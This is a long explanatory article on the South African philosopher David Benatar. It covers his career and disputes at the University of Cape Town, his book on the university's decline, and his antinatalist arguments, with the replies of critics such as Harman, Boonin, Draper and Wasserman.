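# David Benatar: his career, his books and his case against having children

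## Education, posts and conflict at the University of Cape Town

David Benatar (born 1966) is a South African moral philosopher. He spent most of his career at the University of Cape Town (UCT), where he headed the philosophy department and is now emeritus professor. He is best known for antinatalism, the view that it is morally wrong to bring new people into existence. There are several arguments for this view, and Benatar's is that coming into existence always harms the person who is created. According to the abstract on UCT's page for his 2006 book, *Better Never to Have Been*, procreation "is always wrong".

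He is also a philosophical pessimist, in the sense that he holds that life is on the whole much worse than people think. A cheerful person could hold this view, because it is about how good human lives are. Benatar (2014), in *Practical philosophy*, described philosophers who think that some lives can be better than others while "no life can be really good", and added that being unpalatable is not enough reason to reject such a view. Pessimism and the view that having children is wrong support each other, but they are separate. A pessimist might think that parents do nothing wrong, and someone who thinks better of life might still object to creating people who cannot agree to it.

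Benatar returned to both views in *Debating Procreation* (2015), written with David Wasserman, and in *The Human Predicament* (2017). Between the first book and these two, he published *The Second Sexism* (2012), on discrimination against men and boys.

### Posts

Benatar earned his first degree and his doctorate at UCT. He then worked in the United States as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison (1993–95) and a visiting assistant professor at the College of Charleston in South Carolina (1995–97), according to an author note on the bookseller Powell's website. Back in Cape Town, he won the university's Distinguished Teacher Award in 1999, and he was a senior lecturer when the note appeared.

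Benatar headed the philosophy department from 2005 to 2018, according to William Gild, a reviewer writing for the South African news site Politicsweb. Publications from 2012, 2014 and 2016 also describe him as head of department, but Gild is the only source for the start and end dates.

Benatar has also directed UCT's Bioethics Centre, which his father, the physician Solomon Benatar, set up in 1985 as a unit within the Department of Medicine. According to the university's history of the centre, UCT formally approved the unit as the Bioethics Centre in 1992 and put it under the joint care of the health sciences faculty and the philosophy department in 2009. By then, doctors and philosophers had been teaching ethics to medical students together for twenty years. Solomon Benatar remained director until the end of 2012. The university's *Emeritus Professor David Benatar* page, in a version from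 his sabbatical of July 2022 to June 2023, lists David Benatar as director.

Benatar lists visiting posts in *Very Practical Ethics* (2024) at Brandeis, Emory and Princeton, at the US National Institutes of Health, and at Western and Toronto in Canada. His current University of Cape Town profile describes him as an emeritus professor living in North America. At Toronto's Centre for Ethics, he gave a seminar arguing that there is vastly more injustice than justice in the world. Someone objected that he had left out an enormous amount of justice, since people often refrain from doing what they should not do. In *The Curious Case of Absent Injustice*, Benatar announced a second seminar, where he planned to defend his view against the objection.

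Much of his work is in applied ethics and doesn't concern whether to have children. He edited collections on everyday ethics (2002) and contested surgeries (2006), and another with David Archard on bearing and rearing children (2010). With Michael Benatar he wrote papers on infant male circumcision and on whether fetuses feel pain, and his booklet on forgiveness came out in Croatian in 2020. *Very Practical Ethics*, which Oxford University Press published in October 2024, brings together this side of his work. He chose problems that most people face daily and whose answers an individual can usually act on, including when sex is morally permissible and how people should address one another. He has also written an essay on forms of address for the magazine Psyche, summarised on its *David Benatar* page. He finds it paradoxical that people now take care to honour each other's preferred pronouns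 but, over the same period, have begun to neglect formal address, and he suggests a rethink. The argument rests on consistency, since anyone who thinks that respect governs the choice of a pronoun has some reason to ask whether it also governs the rest of the greeting.

### The quarrel over race, and the protests

Benatar's dispute with his university began well before the protests that made it famous. In 2007 he used his inaugural lecture as professor to argue against racial preference in university appointments. He accepted that South Africa had to rectify the injustice of apartheid, but denied that preferring candidates by race was the right way to do it. He thought class was more relevant than race, and complained that critics who pointed to the class divide never explained why race should be used as a proxy for it.

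Several colleagues answered that he had ignored history and context. In a letter that the University of Cape Town printed, Sam Raditlhalo accused him of "right-wing politics" beneath a "façade of gentility". In *Respect and Honesty*, Benatar (2007) replied that almost all his critics had committed textbook fallacies, above all attacking the speaker instead of the argument. He wrote that people can agree about the legacy of racism without thinking that racial preference is the remedy, just as they can agree about the tragedy of AIDS without treating it with beetroot and garlic. South Africa's health minister at the time had recommended both. Benatar's reply is logically sound, but it was unlikely to placate his critics.

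In March 2015 a student activist, Chumani Maxwele, threw human excrement over the campus statue of Cecil Rhodes, the mining magnate and colonial politician. UCT removed the statue within a month. Rhodes Must Fall, the movement that had formed around the statue, contributed to Fees Must Fall, a national campaign against rising student fees. Protesters also demanded a "decolonised" curriculum, with more room for African contexts and theories. In *Ivory towers as contested spaces*, Carolissen (2022) notes that two UCT researchers had reported the same discontents in 2001, to little effect. In the two years after Maxwele's protest, protesters shut the university several times. They burned paintings, vehicles and the vice-chancellor's office, and students lost a third of a semester to the long shutdown of 2016.

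In *Academic climate change at UCT*, an essay from April 2017, Benatar called the campus "deeply toxic". He began with the protesters' crimes, but also argued that the leadership under the vice-chancellor, Max Price, gave in each time, that each concession emboldened those who had won it, and that most staff and students stopped speaking up for fear of being accused of racism. In one example, a lecturer set an exam question asking for "the reasons for the impossibility of friendship between blacks and whites", which left students no way to disagree. Benatar withheld most names, partly to protect his informants, so many of the incidents are hard for an outsider to check. He also conceded that nobody had hard data on morale, and urged the university to run a survey.

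*The Fall of the University of Cape Town* (2021) makes the same case over more than 400 pages, much of it with documents. One of his examples is from 2016, when the university's Academic Freedom Committee, on which Benatar sat, stood by its invitation to Flemming Rose to give the annual lecture on academic freedom. Rose was the Danish editor who had published cartoons of the prophet Muhammad. Price cancelled the invitation himself because he feared violent reprisals, according to BusinessLIVE's *The man who saw the abyss only to fall into the gutter* (2023). Benatar replies that Rose spoke without incident the following year. That counts against Price's estimate of the danger, though one quiet visit doesn't show how large the risk was in 2016.

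The second episode came after Price had left. In June 2020 the economist Nicoli Nattrass published preliminary research on why black students were less likely than others to consider studying biological sciences. She found that career aspirations, attitudes to evolution and experience with animals accounted for most of the variation. The Black Academic Caucus, a staff group, demanded a retraction, and the new vice-chancellor, Mamokgethi Phakeng, telephoned the journal's editor to ask her to withdraw the paper. The journal declined, and later ran a special edition of responses with a reply from Nattrass. *Bad theory, critical violence, and the threat to freedom of thought* (Harvey, 2022) recounts the affair from the book and quotes Benatar's comment that such attempts "are not justifiable merely because they fail". The affair is probably Benatar's best evidence for the charge against the leadership,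 because it involved no arson or threats, only the vice-chancellor's pressure on a journal.

By the time the book appeared, Benatar had stopped hoping to change anything. "The institution has probably passed a tipping point," he told the SA Jewish Report in *UCT has become 'University of Capitulation', says professor*.

### How reviewers took the book

According to the Daily Friend review *Fear and loathing at the University of Cape Town* (2022), none of South Africa's major presses would publish the manuscript, and the publishing arm of Politicsweb issued it. The reviewer admired Benatar's courage but wished he had had a much better editor. Gild praised the book's "careful and painstaking analysis" and saw little polemic in it. Christopher Merrett, whose ANFASA review is titled *The Fall of the University of Cape Town*, had lived through similar turmoil at the University of KwaZulu-Natal.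 He agreed with Benatar that dictatorial management had damaged KwaZulu-Natal, while management too weak to deal with student crime had damaged Cape Town. Harvey read the book as a record of what critical race theory does to a university once it becomes dominant.

Some of this praise came from sources connected to Benatar or his publisher. Gild wrote on the publisher's own site, and Harvey tells readers at the outset that he is a former student of Benatar's.

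The less friendly reviewers do not deny the fires or the intimidation, but they criticise how the book explains them. Carolissen, a psychologist at Stellenbosch University, found the book readable and worth having, but regretted that it did not discuss how universities everywhere have to teach more students with less money. She had also hoped for some direction at the end, but found only a call for strong leadership, with no account of what a strong leader would do.

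Attwell made the more searching criticism in *On The fall of the University of Cape Town by David Benatar*, though he had good reason to side with Benatar. He had twice been a candidate for dean of humanities at UCT, and the book presents him as having been passed over on racial grounds. He wrote his assessment as a conversation with an invented retired philosopher. He grants that the book is courageous and the most detailed account so far. But he objects that Benatar expects people to be reasonable, and that when other forces plainly drive them, "the more you insist on reason the more you paint yourself into a corner". Attwell would have looked harder at those forces, including a corrupt and failing government and a generation with poor economic prospects. Benatar also thinks the university should have called in the police sooner, and Attwell replies that this assumes the South African police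 could make a show of force without killing anyone.

Benatar answered Attwell in January 2022. In a line quoted on LitNet's *David Benatar* page, he argued that weighing the different issues at stake is exactly "where we need arguments, including evidence". He is right, and his point answers any suggestion that reason was the wrong way to judge what happened. It is a weaker answer to Attwell's worry about the police, which is already an argument about whether the evidence shows that earlier force would have prevented more harm than it caused. The two men agree that UCT could have tried one remedy, polling its staff and students, as the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg did during its own protests.

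Others rejected the case outright. Adam Haupt, a professor of media studies at UCT, argued that Benatar's call to use the law against activists undermined academic freedom and the right to peaceful protest, and accused him of "liquid racism". According to Harvey, Benatar retorted that arson is hardly peaceful. In a comment under the SA Jewish Report interview, a reader signing as Max Price wrote that he was "proud of what I and my executive achieved at UCT".

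The dispute continued after the book was published. In *The fall of UCT will continue*, Benatar (2022) argued that accusations of racism still shielded the university's leaders from scrutiny. In October 2024, he attacked another vice-chancellor in *UCT falls yet further* for putting a visiting speaker's lecture on hold.

### The accusation of 2016

In early 2016, at the height of the protests, a student publicly called Benatar racist, sexist and ableist. She had missed lectures in his ethics course after a traumatic event, and he had refused her the certificate she needed to sit the exam. She also cited his writings in support of her charge. That March, Petersen reported in the Cape Times on the charge and on Price's decision to grant her the certificate "on compassionate grounds".

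Benatar gave his side in 2020 in *Benatar Responds to Student's Accusations and the Reporting about Them*, a post on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers. He wrote that the student had missed more than a third of the lectures even though he had accepted every medical note. The disciplinary charges against her also covered signing an attendance register falsely and harassing office staff. He quotes Price as "emphatically" rejecting any suggestion that the decision was racist. Myburgh's *The Fallist and the Professor*, a chronology sympathetic to Benatar, supports his account of her attendance by quoting the deputy vice-chancellor who turned down her appeal. A tribunal found her guilty in her absence, but an appeal body set the finding aside because she had been given too little notice. Phakeng withdrew all the charges on condition that she submit an "unconditional retraction" and an apology,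 which she did in February 2019.

In her apology, the student still maintained that Benatar had refused to acknowledge her medical certificate, which he denies. She also told Politicsweb that Myburgh's draft was "littered with lies". The account of one meeting comes from Benatar alone. He says that only the student spoke and that she left when his turn came. He also says that Phakeng had assured him she would not drop the charges. In Myburgh's milder version, Phakeng first indicated that dropping them would be inappropriate.

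The editor of Daily Nous, who had reported the accusation in 2016, apologised for perhaps contributing to a misleading picture of Benatar. Some of the site's readers had at the time cited his antinatalism and his work on sexism against men as signs of prejudice. Benatar called these "cheap shots". His views on procreation had no bearing on whether he had treated one student unfairly, which depended on attendance registers and medical notes.

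## Better Never to Have Been: why he thinks coming into existence is always a harm

Benatar first published his case against having children in *Why it is better never to come into existence*, a 1997 article in the American Philosophical Quarterly. He questioned the common assumption that, other things being equal, people do nothing wrong when they create someone whose life will be good on the whole. He also presented the asymmetry argument, which compares existing with never existing, and doubted that people can judge the quality of their own lives. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he developed both ideas at length, giving a chapter to how people judge their own lives and adding a fourth piece of support for the asymmetry to the article's three. He also applied his conclusion to early abortion, which he thinks is morally required, and to human extinction.

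The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes such arguments as "philanthropic", because they focus on the harm that procreation does to the person it creates.

### Pain, pleasure and the person who never exists

The asymmetry argument compares two situations. In one, a person called X exists and has both pains and pleasures. In the other, X never exists. Benatar evaluates them like this:

| | X exists | X never exists |
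|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good, even if nobody enjoys its absence |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad, unless somebody is deprived of it |

Pain and pleasure stand for harms and benefits of every kind. Hardly anyone disputes the left-hand column. The disagreement is over the right-hand column, where the absence of pain counts in favour of never existing but the absence of pleasure doesn't count against it.

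Benatar calls the absence of pain good even when nobody exists to benefit from it, which sounds odd. In *Every Conceivable Harm*, a long 2012 reply to critics, he explains that he means the word comparatively. Absent pain is "good" in that it is better than the pain X would have felt, judged by the interests X would have had. Absent pleasure is "not bad" in that it is no worse than the pleasure X would have felt. He accepts that the absence of either from an empty world is, taken by itself, neither good nor bad.

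He suspects that most people accept all this until they see where it leads. So he also argues that the asymmetry is the best explanation of four judgements that are already widely held:

- We have a duty not to create people who would be miserable, but no duty to create people who would be happy.
- It is strange to have a child for the sake of the benefits the child will get. It isn't strange to decide against having one because the child would suffer.
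- Parents can regret, for a suffering child's sake, that they created that child. Nobody can regret, for the sake of a happy child who never existed, having failed to create one.
- We are rightly sad about people who suffer far away, but we don't grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island. (This is the one that the book added.)

David Spurrett, one of the critics Benatar answers there, denied that the first judgement is common, since many religious people and nationalists believe in a duty to reproduce. Benatar replied that they reproduce for God or the nation, whereas he was writing about duties grounded in the child's own interests. That deals with the example, but Spurrett also pointed out that people do say they want a child for the child's sake. Benatar answered that people also address the dead as "you" in eulogies, which doesn't make it any less strange.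 This reply is weaker, because a mourner usually knows that the dead can't hear, while the would-be parent may mean exactly what he says.

### Ten units of pain and ninety of pleasure

Suppose a couple could have a child whose life would contain 10 units of pain and 90 of pleasure. Subtracting the pain from the pleasure gives the life a value of 80, compared with zero for never existing. Even if we give never existing a value of 10 for the pain it avoids, the life still has the higher value.

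Benatar compares the rows of his table one at a time. Never existing is better with regard to pain, because the child would suffer 10 units if it existed and there would be none otherwise. The 90 units of pleasure would be good for the child, but they are no advantage over their absence, because if the child never exists, nobody is deprived of them. Never existing therefore has one advantage and existing has none, so Benatar concludes that coming into existence is a harm.

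Benatar's conclusion does not depend on how much the pleasure in a life outweighs the pain. The philosopher David Boonin imagined a Lucky Child with a million units of pleasure and only 100 of pain. Benatar replied that this child is lucky compared with other children, but not lucky enough if he is actually brought into existence. Brill (2012), in *Sick and Healthy*, noted that the argument seems to apply even to a life whose only misfortune is a single pin-prick. The only exception is a life with nothing bad in it, which is "neither a harm nor a benefit" according to the book, as Brown quotes it.

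Benatar rejects the addition because it counts absent pleasure as zero. That makes the 90 units of pleasure an advantage over their absence, which he denies by calling absent pleasure "not bad". Thaddeus Metz, another critic, objected that we can't know whether existence is a harm until we know how large the goods and bads are. For Benatar, their size is irrelevant once we accept the four evaluations. His position is consistent, but it depends heavily on the "not bad" entry in the table. Someone who thinks that 90 units of pleasure would be better for the child than nothing will reject that entry.

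He uses an analogy with two people, Sick and Healthy, to make the entry easier to accept. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly. Healthy cannot recover quickly but never falls ill. The capacity for quick recovery is good for Sick, yet Healthy is no worse off without it and is plainly better off overall. Brill objected that quick recovery is valuable only as a means to health, while pleasure is valuable in itself, so its absence is always worse than its presence. Benatar answered that he needed an example of a missing good that deprives nobody, and that the quick recovery Healthy lacks is one.

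He also invented "shmersons", creatures who would get great pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears. There are no shmersons, and Benatar thinks the world is obviously no worse for lacking their pleasure, because it would be good for shmersons and isn't a good that the universe needs more of.

The example is effective against anyone who wants to fill the universe with happiness, but it supports the analogy itself less well. Erik Magnusson argued in 2019 that quick recovery can at best cancel out an illness, whereas the pleasures of a life might far outweigh its pains. Muusavi's student dissertation from Glasgow, *How not to reject Benatar's asymmetry argument*, defends Benatar against Magnusson.

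### Is the absence of pain good for anyone?

One attraction of Benatar's argument is that it offers a solution to the non-identity problem. Harman (2009), in a critical study of the book, illustrates the problem with a woman who has a temporary medical condition. If she conceives now, her child will have a disease that brings some suffering and then death at around forty. If she waits, she will have a different child, who will be healthy. Most people think she should wait. But the first child would have a life worth living and could not have had any other, so it is hard to say how she would wrong that child by not waiting. On Benatar's view, she harms the first child by causing its pains and does not benefit it by causing its pleasures. But his view also implies that she would wrong the healthy child.

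Harman thinks Benatar reaches this result by switching between two meanings of "good". The absence of suffering on an empty island may be good impersonally, meaning that it is a good thing about the world. But to show that parents harm their child, Benatar needs the absence of pain to be good for the child who never exists. In *Still Better Never to Have Been*, Benatar (2012) answered Harman and seven other critics, and insisted, "I am not making an impersonal evaluation".

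Harman had anticipated this. She argues that if missing pain is good relative to the interests of someone who never exists, then missing pleasure should be bad relative to those interests, because that person would have had an interest in pleasure too. She concludes that Benatar needs a deeper asymmetry between good and bad, and that he hasn't supplied one.

His defence is that a symmetrical view would have trouble explaining the four judgements. Harman explains them instead by saying that we have strong reasons not to cause suffering and much weaker ones to cause good experiences, and that we may mistake the rightness of avoiding suffering for something good about the situation that results. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, finds this unsatisfying because we have far more reason to give someone decades of happiness by saving her life than to create a new person who will enjoy decades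 of happiness. Both acts bring about happiness, so a general difference between harming and benefiting doesn't explain why we have more reason to do one than the other.

In *Benatar and the Logic of Betterness*, Bradley (2010) made a more formal objection, based on the meaning of "good". If calling pleasure good means that it is better than its absence, then its absence must be worse, and Benatar contradicts himself by calling that absence "not bad". According to Draper, Benatar replies that pleasure is better than the absence of pleasure in someone who is deprived of it, so the comparison doesn't cover the empty world. Bradley's other definition is harder to avoid. If "good" means better than indifferent, and absent pleasure is neither good nor bad, then absent pleasure seems indifferent, and pleasure is better than it. Benatar himself calls the absence "value-neutral", which is nearly what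 Bradley needs, but he maintains that a thing's value in itself doesn't settle how it compares with something else. He may be right, but this is an unusual claim about value, and the four judgements have to support it.

Boonin tried to explain those judgements without condemning procreation by combining two principles. The first is that the absence of pleasure is worse than its presence, even when nobody exists to miss it, if the possible person's interests would have been better served by having the pleasure. The second is that it is wrong, other things being equal, to make a choice that results in there being an actual person for whom the choice made things worse. A couple who create a miserable child violate the second principle, but a couple who decline to create a happy child don't, because there is no actual person for whom they made things worse. The principles therefore support the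 duty we believe in, not to create miserable children, without implying a duty to create happy ones, and they permit ordinary parents to have children.

Benatar replied, first, that Boonin's first principle assumes the answer. We have to know which lives serve a person's interests before we can apply it, and an antinatalist will say that none do. That is true, though Boonin could say he only needs to show that we are free to reject antinatalism. Benatar's next reply is stronger. Boonin's second principle is about what it is wrong to do, but three of the four judgements aren't about duties. Since Boonin counts missing pleasure as worse, he has to allow that there is something to regret about the empty island.

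Benatar also asked why the second principle should consider only people whom a choice makes worse off. He argued that we could as easily adopt a principle that tells us to choose whatever makes some actual person better off, which would give us a duty to create happy children. He made the same objection to Rivka Weinberg's view that we have obligations only to people who do or will exist. If a couple create a child called Happy, an existing person will benefit. Benatar said Weinberg didn't count him because she considered only what happens when people violate the supposed duty, not when they fulfil it.

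Benatar's argument holds up against these critics better than its conclusion might suggest. They can explain some of the four judgements but have trouble explaining all of them at once. Benatar may not be able to explain them all either. Lohmar argues in *The Problem with Evaluating the Comparative Prudential Value of Procreation Asymmetrically* that no asymmetry in what is better or worse for the person could explain our duties about creating people. The debate continues in recent papers that cite *Benatar and the Logic of Betterness*, including Fumitake Yoshizawa's *The Wrong Inference to the Best Explanation for Anti-Natalism* (2025) and C. J. Leak's *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?* (2026).

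### Accepting the table and denying the conclusion

Draper accepts every entry in Benatar's table but still thinks Benatar is wrong. In his view, the entries reflect a more basic difference, which is that pain is bad whether or not the person who would feel it ever exists, while pleasure has value only if the person exists at some time.

If the child with 10 units of pain and 90 of pleasure exists, pain and pleasure both count, and by that standard existing is much better. If the child never exists, only the pain counts, and by that standard never existing is better. Benatar in effect uses only what the two standards share, the badness of pain. Draper proposes to apply each standard in full and to rank the outcomes only when both give the same ranking. Here they don't, so the outcomes are incomparable, which means that neither is better and they aren't equally good either. If the child would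 instead have 90 units of pain and 10 of pleasure, never existing is better by both standards. On Draper's proposal, that is why we should avoid creating miserable people but have no matching duty to create happy ones.

Incomparability also makes better sense of a painless life. If never existing is exactly as good as a painless life with a little pleasure and as one with a great deal, then those two lives should be equally good, which they obviously aren't. Benatar's description of our attitude to such lives as "indifferent" raises this problem, which Draper's approach avoids.

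Draper's other evidence comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare worlds that contain different people. Derek Parfit, who shaped the field, imagined a world in which only Adam and Eve exist, both blissfully happy, and asked whether adding billions of slightly less happy people would make it worse. Benatar says it would. Draper points out that Benatar must say the same even if the newcomers are happier than Adam and Eve, and finds this "rather absurd".

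Draper prefers one method of ranking to the other mainly because it agrees with common sense, on which nobody with a very good life would have been better off never existing. This would probably not trouble Benatar, since the book's abstract on the University of Cape Town site describes the intuitions against its conclusions as unreliable. But his own case for the asymmetry also rests on intuitions, the four judgements, so he needs a reason to trust those and distrust this one. His reason is that well-documented biases make people think too well of life. Here the asymmetry argument relies on his other argument, which is about how good our lives are.

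### How bad is an ordinary life?

The asymmetry argument also needs help because it doesn't show how serious the harm is. If the argument works, parents whose child suffers one pin-prick in a lifetime of bliss have harmed the child, but few people would blame them. Hallich (2022), in *David Benatarʼs Argument from Asymmetry*, defends the argument but grants that it leaves open whether the harm is minor or grave. Benatar agrees that the asymmetry can't establish antinatalism by itself. The quality-of-life argument is meant to show how large the harm is, and he thinks it could also succeed on its own.

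Benatar first gives three reasons to distrust what people say about their lives. They have an optimism bias, which makes them remember good experiences more readily than bad ones and expect too much of the future. They also adapt to misfortune, and after some time rate their lives about as highly as before, even if nothing has improved. Finally, they judge their lives by comparison with other people's, so they overlook hardships that everybody shares. Benatar concedes that only the optimism bias consistently raises people's ratings, but he says the other two start from ratings that are already too high.

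Brooke Alan Trisel objected that psychologists mostly study undergraduates, many of them American. Benatar replied by returning to the research he had cited. In 1988, Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown had reported that the illusions they described also appear outside colleges. In 1978, Margaret Matlin and David Stang had reviewed studies of other groups, including children and mill-workers. They found that people from normal populations call a remarkably constant percentage of their experiences pleasant, and they knew of only one exception. Trisel also cited two studies, from 1995 and 2003, suggesting that the bias might be peculiar to Western cultures. Benatar replied that both had tested only people's expectations of the future, not their memories or present satisfaction.

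This is decent evidence that people overestimate how good their lives are, although the supporting work he cites dates from 1976 to 1999. It is much weaker evidence of how much they overestimate. Someone who rates her life at nine out of ten may be exaggerating and still have a life that deserves a seven. Saul Smilansky made the related point that people report more happiness in the countries where one would expect them to be happier, so the reports must partly reflect how happy people are. Benatar answered that everyone could be overestimating from a different starting point, much as a thermometer that reads five degrees too high still ranks cities correctly by temperature. That shows how a worldwide illusion could fit the data, but not how large the illusion is.

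Michael Hauskeller took the opposing side in a 2022 paper subtitled *A Defence of Cheery Optimism*. In *Misconceived*, Benatar (2022) replied to him and to other critics in the same journal issue.

To show that the error is large, Benatar lists what people leave out, from the hours everyone spends hungry, thirsty or tired to terrible suffering such as persistent pain. Trisel had quoted a World Health Organization study in which 22 per cent of primary care patients had suffered persistent pain in the previous year, and found it reassuring that the other 78 per cent had not. Benatar replied that the chance of persistent pain over a lifetime must be much higher than in a single year. He also cited a report that more than 116 million Americans had pain lasting weeks to years, and noted that morphine and codeine were almost unavailable in more than 150 countries.

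Harman doubts that being hungry or tired is usually bad. Her more serious objection is that some good things may far outweigh the bad ones. On a modest version of John Stuart Mill's view that some pleasures are of a higher quality than others, love and rewarding work might outweigh a great many aches, and perhaps even cancer at a young age. She is inclined to think there are no higher-quality pains, though she allows that knowing one's children are suffering horribly might be one. Her doubt about such pains seems too quick, because if love can make a life so much better, losing the people one loves could presumably make it much worse.

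Benatar measures lives against a far more demanding standard, which is how much we could have of the things people already value, such as health, understanding and a long life, in the best life imaginable. By that measure we know very little and die early. Trisel thought it unfair to judge human lives by a perfection that the laws of nature rule out. Benatar compared his standard to marking an essay out of 100, which a teacher can do without expecting anyone to get full marks. But a life can fall well short of perfection without being bad, just as an essay marked at 65 isn't a bad essay. To show that lives are very bad, and not just much worse than they could be, Benatar has to rely on the list of actual suffering.

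Benatar also has a more modest argument from risk for readers who remain unpersuaded. Any child might suffer something dreadful, and he compares having one to playing Russian roulette with the gun pointed at somebody else. Smilansky replied that people accept serious risks all the time. Benatar answered that they accept them for themselves, whereas the child has no say. Many people who reject the asymmetry could accept the argument from risk, but it gives them a reason for caution whose strength depends on the odds, and parents with good prospects might reasonably decide the risk is acceptable.

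### Lives worth starting and lives worth continuing

Benatar replies to critics, who often say that most lives are "worth living", that the phrase confuses two questions: whether a life is worth starting and whether it is worth continuing. Someone who already exists has an interest in continuing to exist, usually a strong one, and it takes a great deal of suffering to outweigh it. Before a life starts, there is no such interest to weigh against its harms, so the standard for starting a life should be higher than the standard for continuing one. He thinks that no actual life is worth starting, though many are worth continuing.

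Benatar distinguishes between a life worth starting and a life worth continuing. He thinks being born without a limb is bad enough to make a life not worth starting, though nobody would say that it makes a life not worth continuing. Christopher Belshaw, who is also an antinatalist, found it hard to see how a missing limb could make a life "not worth living". Benatar replied that this phrase blurs the distinction, and that he could use another condition as his example if this one didn't work. He had made the same distinction in his reply to Trisel by comparing it to marking essays, where a teacher uses one scale but requires a higher mark for a first than for a pass.

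Harman accepts that there could be lives between the two standards, but she doubts that Benatar can put ordinary lives there. He describes them as awful, not just slightly too bad to start, and if they are awful it is hard to see why most of them should be worth continuing. Replying to other critics who had raised the same worry, Benatar says that a life can be a serious harm because of what will happen near its end, or because of what happened long ago, and still be well worth continuing today. He adds that the worse it is to die, the more suffering a person can have reason to put up with in order to stay alive.

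## Debating Procreation and The Human Predicament: harm to others, death and extinction

The two arguments in *Better Never to Have Been* are about the harm life does to the person who is born. Benatar added a third, about the harm that person does to others, in *Debating Procreation* (2015), which he wrote with David Wasserman, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health.

Each author wrote five chapters. Benatar argues that having children is always wrong, and Wasserman argues that it is sometimes permissible. The debate is lopsided, because Wasserman replies to Benatar at length and Benatar hardly replies at all. Magnusson (2016) and Lancaster-Thomas (2017) complained about this in reviews titled *Debating Procreation*. Benatar gives some of the missing rebuttal in a joint interview, the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Ethics in Focus with David Benatar and David Wasserman*.

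### The misanthropic argument

Benatar calls his new argument misanthropic because it appeals to the dark side of human nature. It goes like this:

1. We have a presumptive duty not to create new members of any species that inflicts suffering and death on a huge scale and will probably go on doing so.
2. Humans inflict suffering and death on that scale.
3. So we have a presumptive duty not to create new humans.

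The argument doesn't depend on how the child's own life will go, so someone who thought nearly every life was a delight could still accept it. Benatar sees no conflict in using it alongside his other arguments, since one can want to spare people suffering and also recognise how much of it they cause.

He spends most of the chapter on the second premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* entry quotes his figures from a parallel chapter of the same year. Mass killers have murdered many hundreds of millions of people, and Genghis Khan alone was responsible for the deaths of 11.1 per cent of everyone on earth. Every year people slaughter over 63 billion land animals for food and kill about 103.6 billion aquatic animals for food and other uses. These figures exclude some five billion sea animals that fishing nets catch by accident and at least 115 million animals in laboratories.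 Benatar also counts pollution and climate change, which harm both people and animals.

Benatar argues that a child can do a great deal of harm without being cruel, because the average meat eater consumes at least 1,690 animals in a lifetime. This is his answer to parents who may say that their own child won't hurt anybody.

The first premise is only that we should not create members of a destructive species ourselves. It doesn't imply that anyone should kill existing members or stop other people from breeding them. Benatar imagines someone breeding a new kind of animal as destructive as humans. We would condemn the breeder, and Benatar thinks we should judge human procreation by the same standard.

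Because the duty is presumptive, a good enough reason could defeat it, most obviously the good that people do. Benatar doubts that saving two lives makes up for one murder, and he doesn't count benefits to future generations, who would not exist if people did their duty. He allows that a particular child might do enough good to justify its creation, but thinks parents cannot know this beforehand. He concludes in the abstract of *The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-natalism* (2015) that the duty is "very rarely if ever defeated". He told the Prindle Institute that this argument is not quite as categorical as his others.

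Magnusson suspected that Benatar had defended the first premise too briefly. The argument also depends heavily on harm to animals, because it is otherwise hard to say whether an ordinary person does more harm than good. Most people never kill anyone, and many spend their working lives helping others. Benatar therefore has a serious case against a family that eats meat, but a weaker one against vegans who can expect their children to stay vegan.

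In 2020 Benatar drew a related conclusion from the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that we ought to prevent bad things when we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Raising a child in a rich country costs between $200,000 and $300,000, money that could relieve a lot of extreme poverty. Benatar argued that anyone who accepts Singer's reasoning must conclude that affluent people should not have children for now.

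### Wasserman's case for having children

Wasserman mainly objects to Benatar's step from harm to wrongdoing. Even if the asymmetry argument is sound and every child is worse off for having been born, Wasserman thinks that a decent and enjoyable life would leave a child's complaint against its parents "a pretty feeble one", because parents don't have to do the best possible thing for their children in all circumstances. He also thinks the quality-of-life argument judges human lives by standards from outside any human point of view and puts too much weight on each moment of suffering. Someone looking back from a deathbed may see the bad times as part of a life that went well.

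His own view is more demanding than most parents would think. He holds that they must reasonably expect the child to consider its life worth living, and must want the child partly for the child's own good. As examples of such reasons, he cites in the interview a study of prospective fathers who wanted to give a child love and a good home, or to share what they knew. Wanting to keep up with friends or give one's parents a grandchild is not enough alone. But parents needn't try to have the happiest child they could, since the child they do have is no worse off because a different child might have been happier.

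Wasserman argues that motives for having children matter because "life is so damn difficult and risky", which concedes a good deal to Benatar. He admits that he has no knockdown argument for a requirement about motives. Magnusson notes that Wasserman spends less than a page on the general question of whether a motive can make an act permissible, although his position depends on the answer.

Benatar replied in the interview by asking parents to picture how their child may die. In the United States, he said, one in four men and one in five women will die from cancer. He thinks anyone who tries to say how much good would outweigh such a death soon sounds callous. Perhaps they do, but it doesn't follow that the good in a long life can't outweigh such a death. When the interviewer suggested that most people would have agreed to be born, Benatar answered that people lobotomised without their consent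 might not mind afterwards either.

Wasserman is less convincing on the misanthropic argument. He says parents may give their children the benefit of the doubt, as long as they are vigilant, and that to do otherwise would be "a kind of preventative extinction". This is a good answer to the fear that one's child will turn out to be a murderer. But Benatar argued that well-raised children of good parents do a lot of damage, mostly without malice, and ordinary vigilance won't prevent that. Wasserman's better reply is that harm to animals matters less than Benatar thinks, although he says Benatar's arguments have led him to give it more weight than he used to.

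### Meaning on earth and in the universe

Benatar returned to the quality of life in *The Human Predicament* (2017) and added chapters on meaning, death and suicide. In *Miserable, Meaningless Lives and Unwelcome Deaths*, Klampfer (2024) describes the additions as "extra layers of dark paint".

In The Human Predicament, Benatar argues that a life can have meaning from a human point of view, because a person can make a difference to a family, a community or humanity. But he thinks no life can have cosmic meaning, because we make no difference to the universe beyond Earth and eventually it will be as if we had never lived. He finds this "deeply disturbing" and thinks death makes it worse. He also treats the lack of cosmic meaning as a reason against creating more people.

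*How Human Life Matters in the Universe* (2019) disputes the facts, arguing that humans have already transcended their limits in ways that give life some cosmic meaning, and that we could gain more by discovering how life originated. It's hard to see how that discovery, though wonderful, would affect a distant galaxy.

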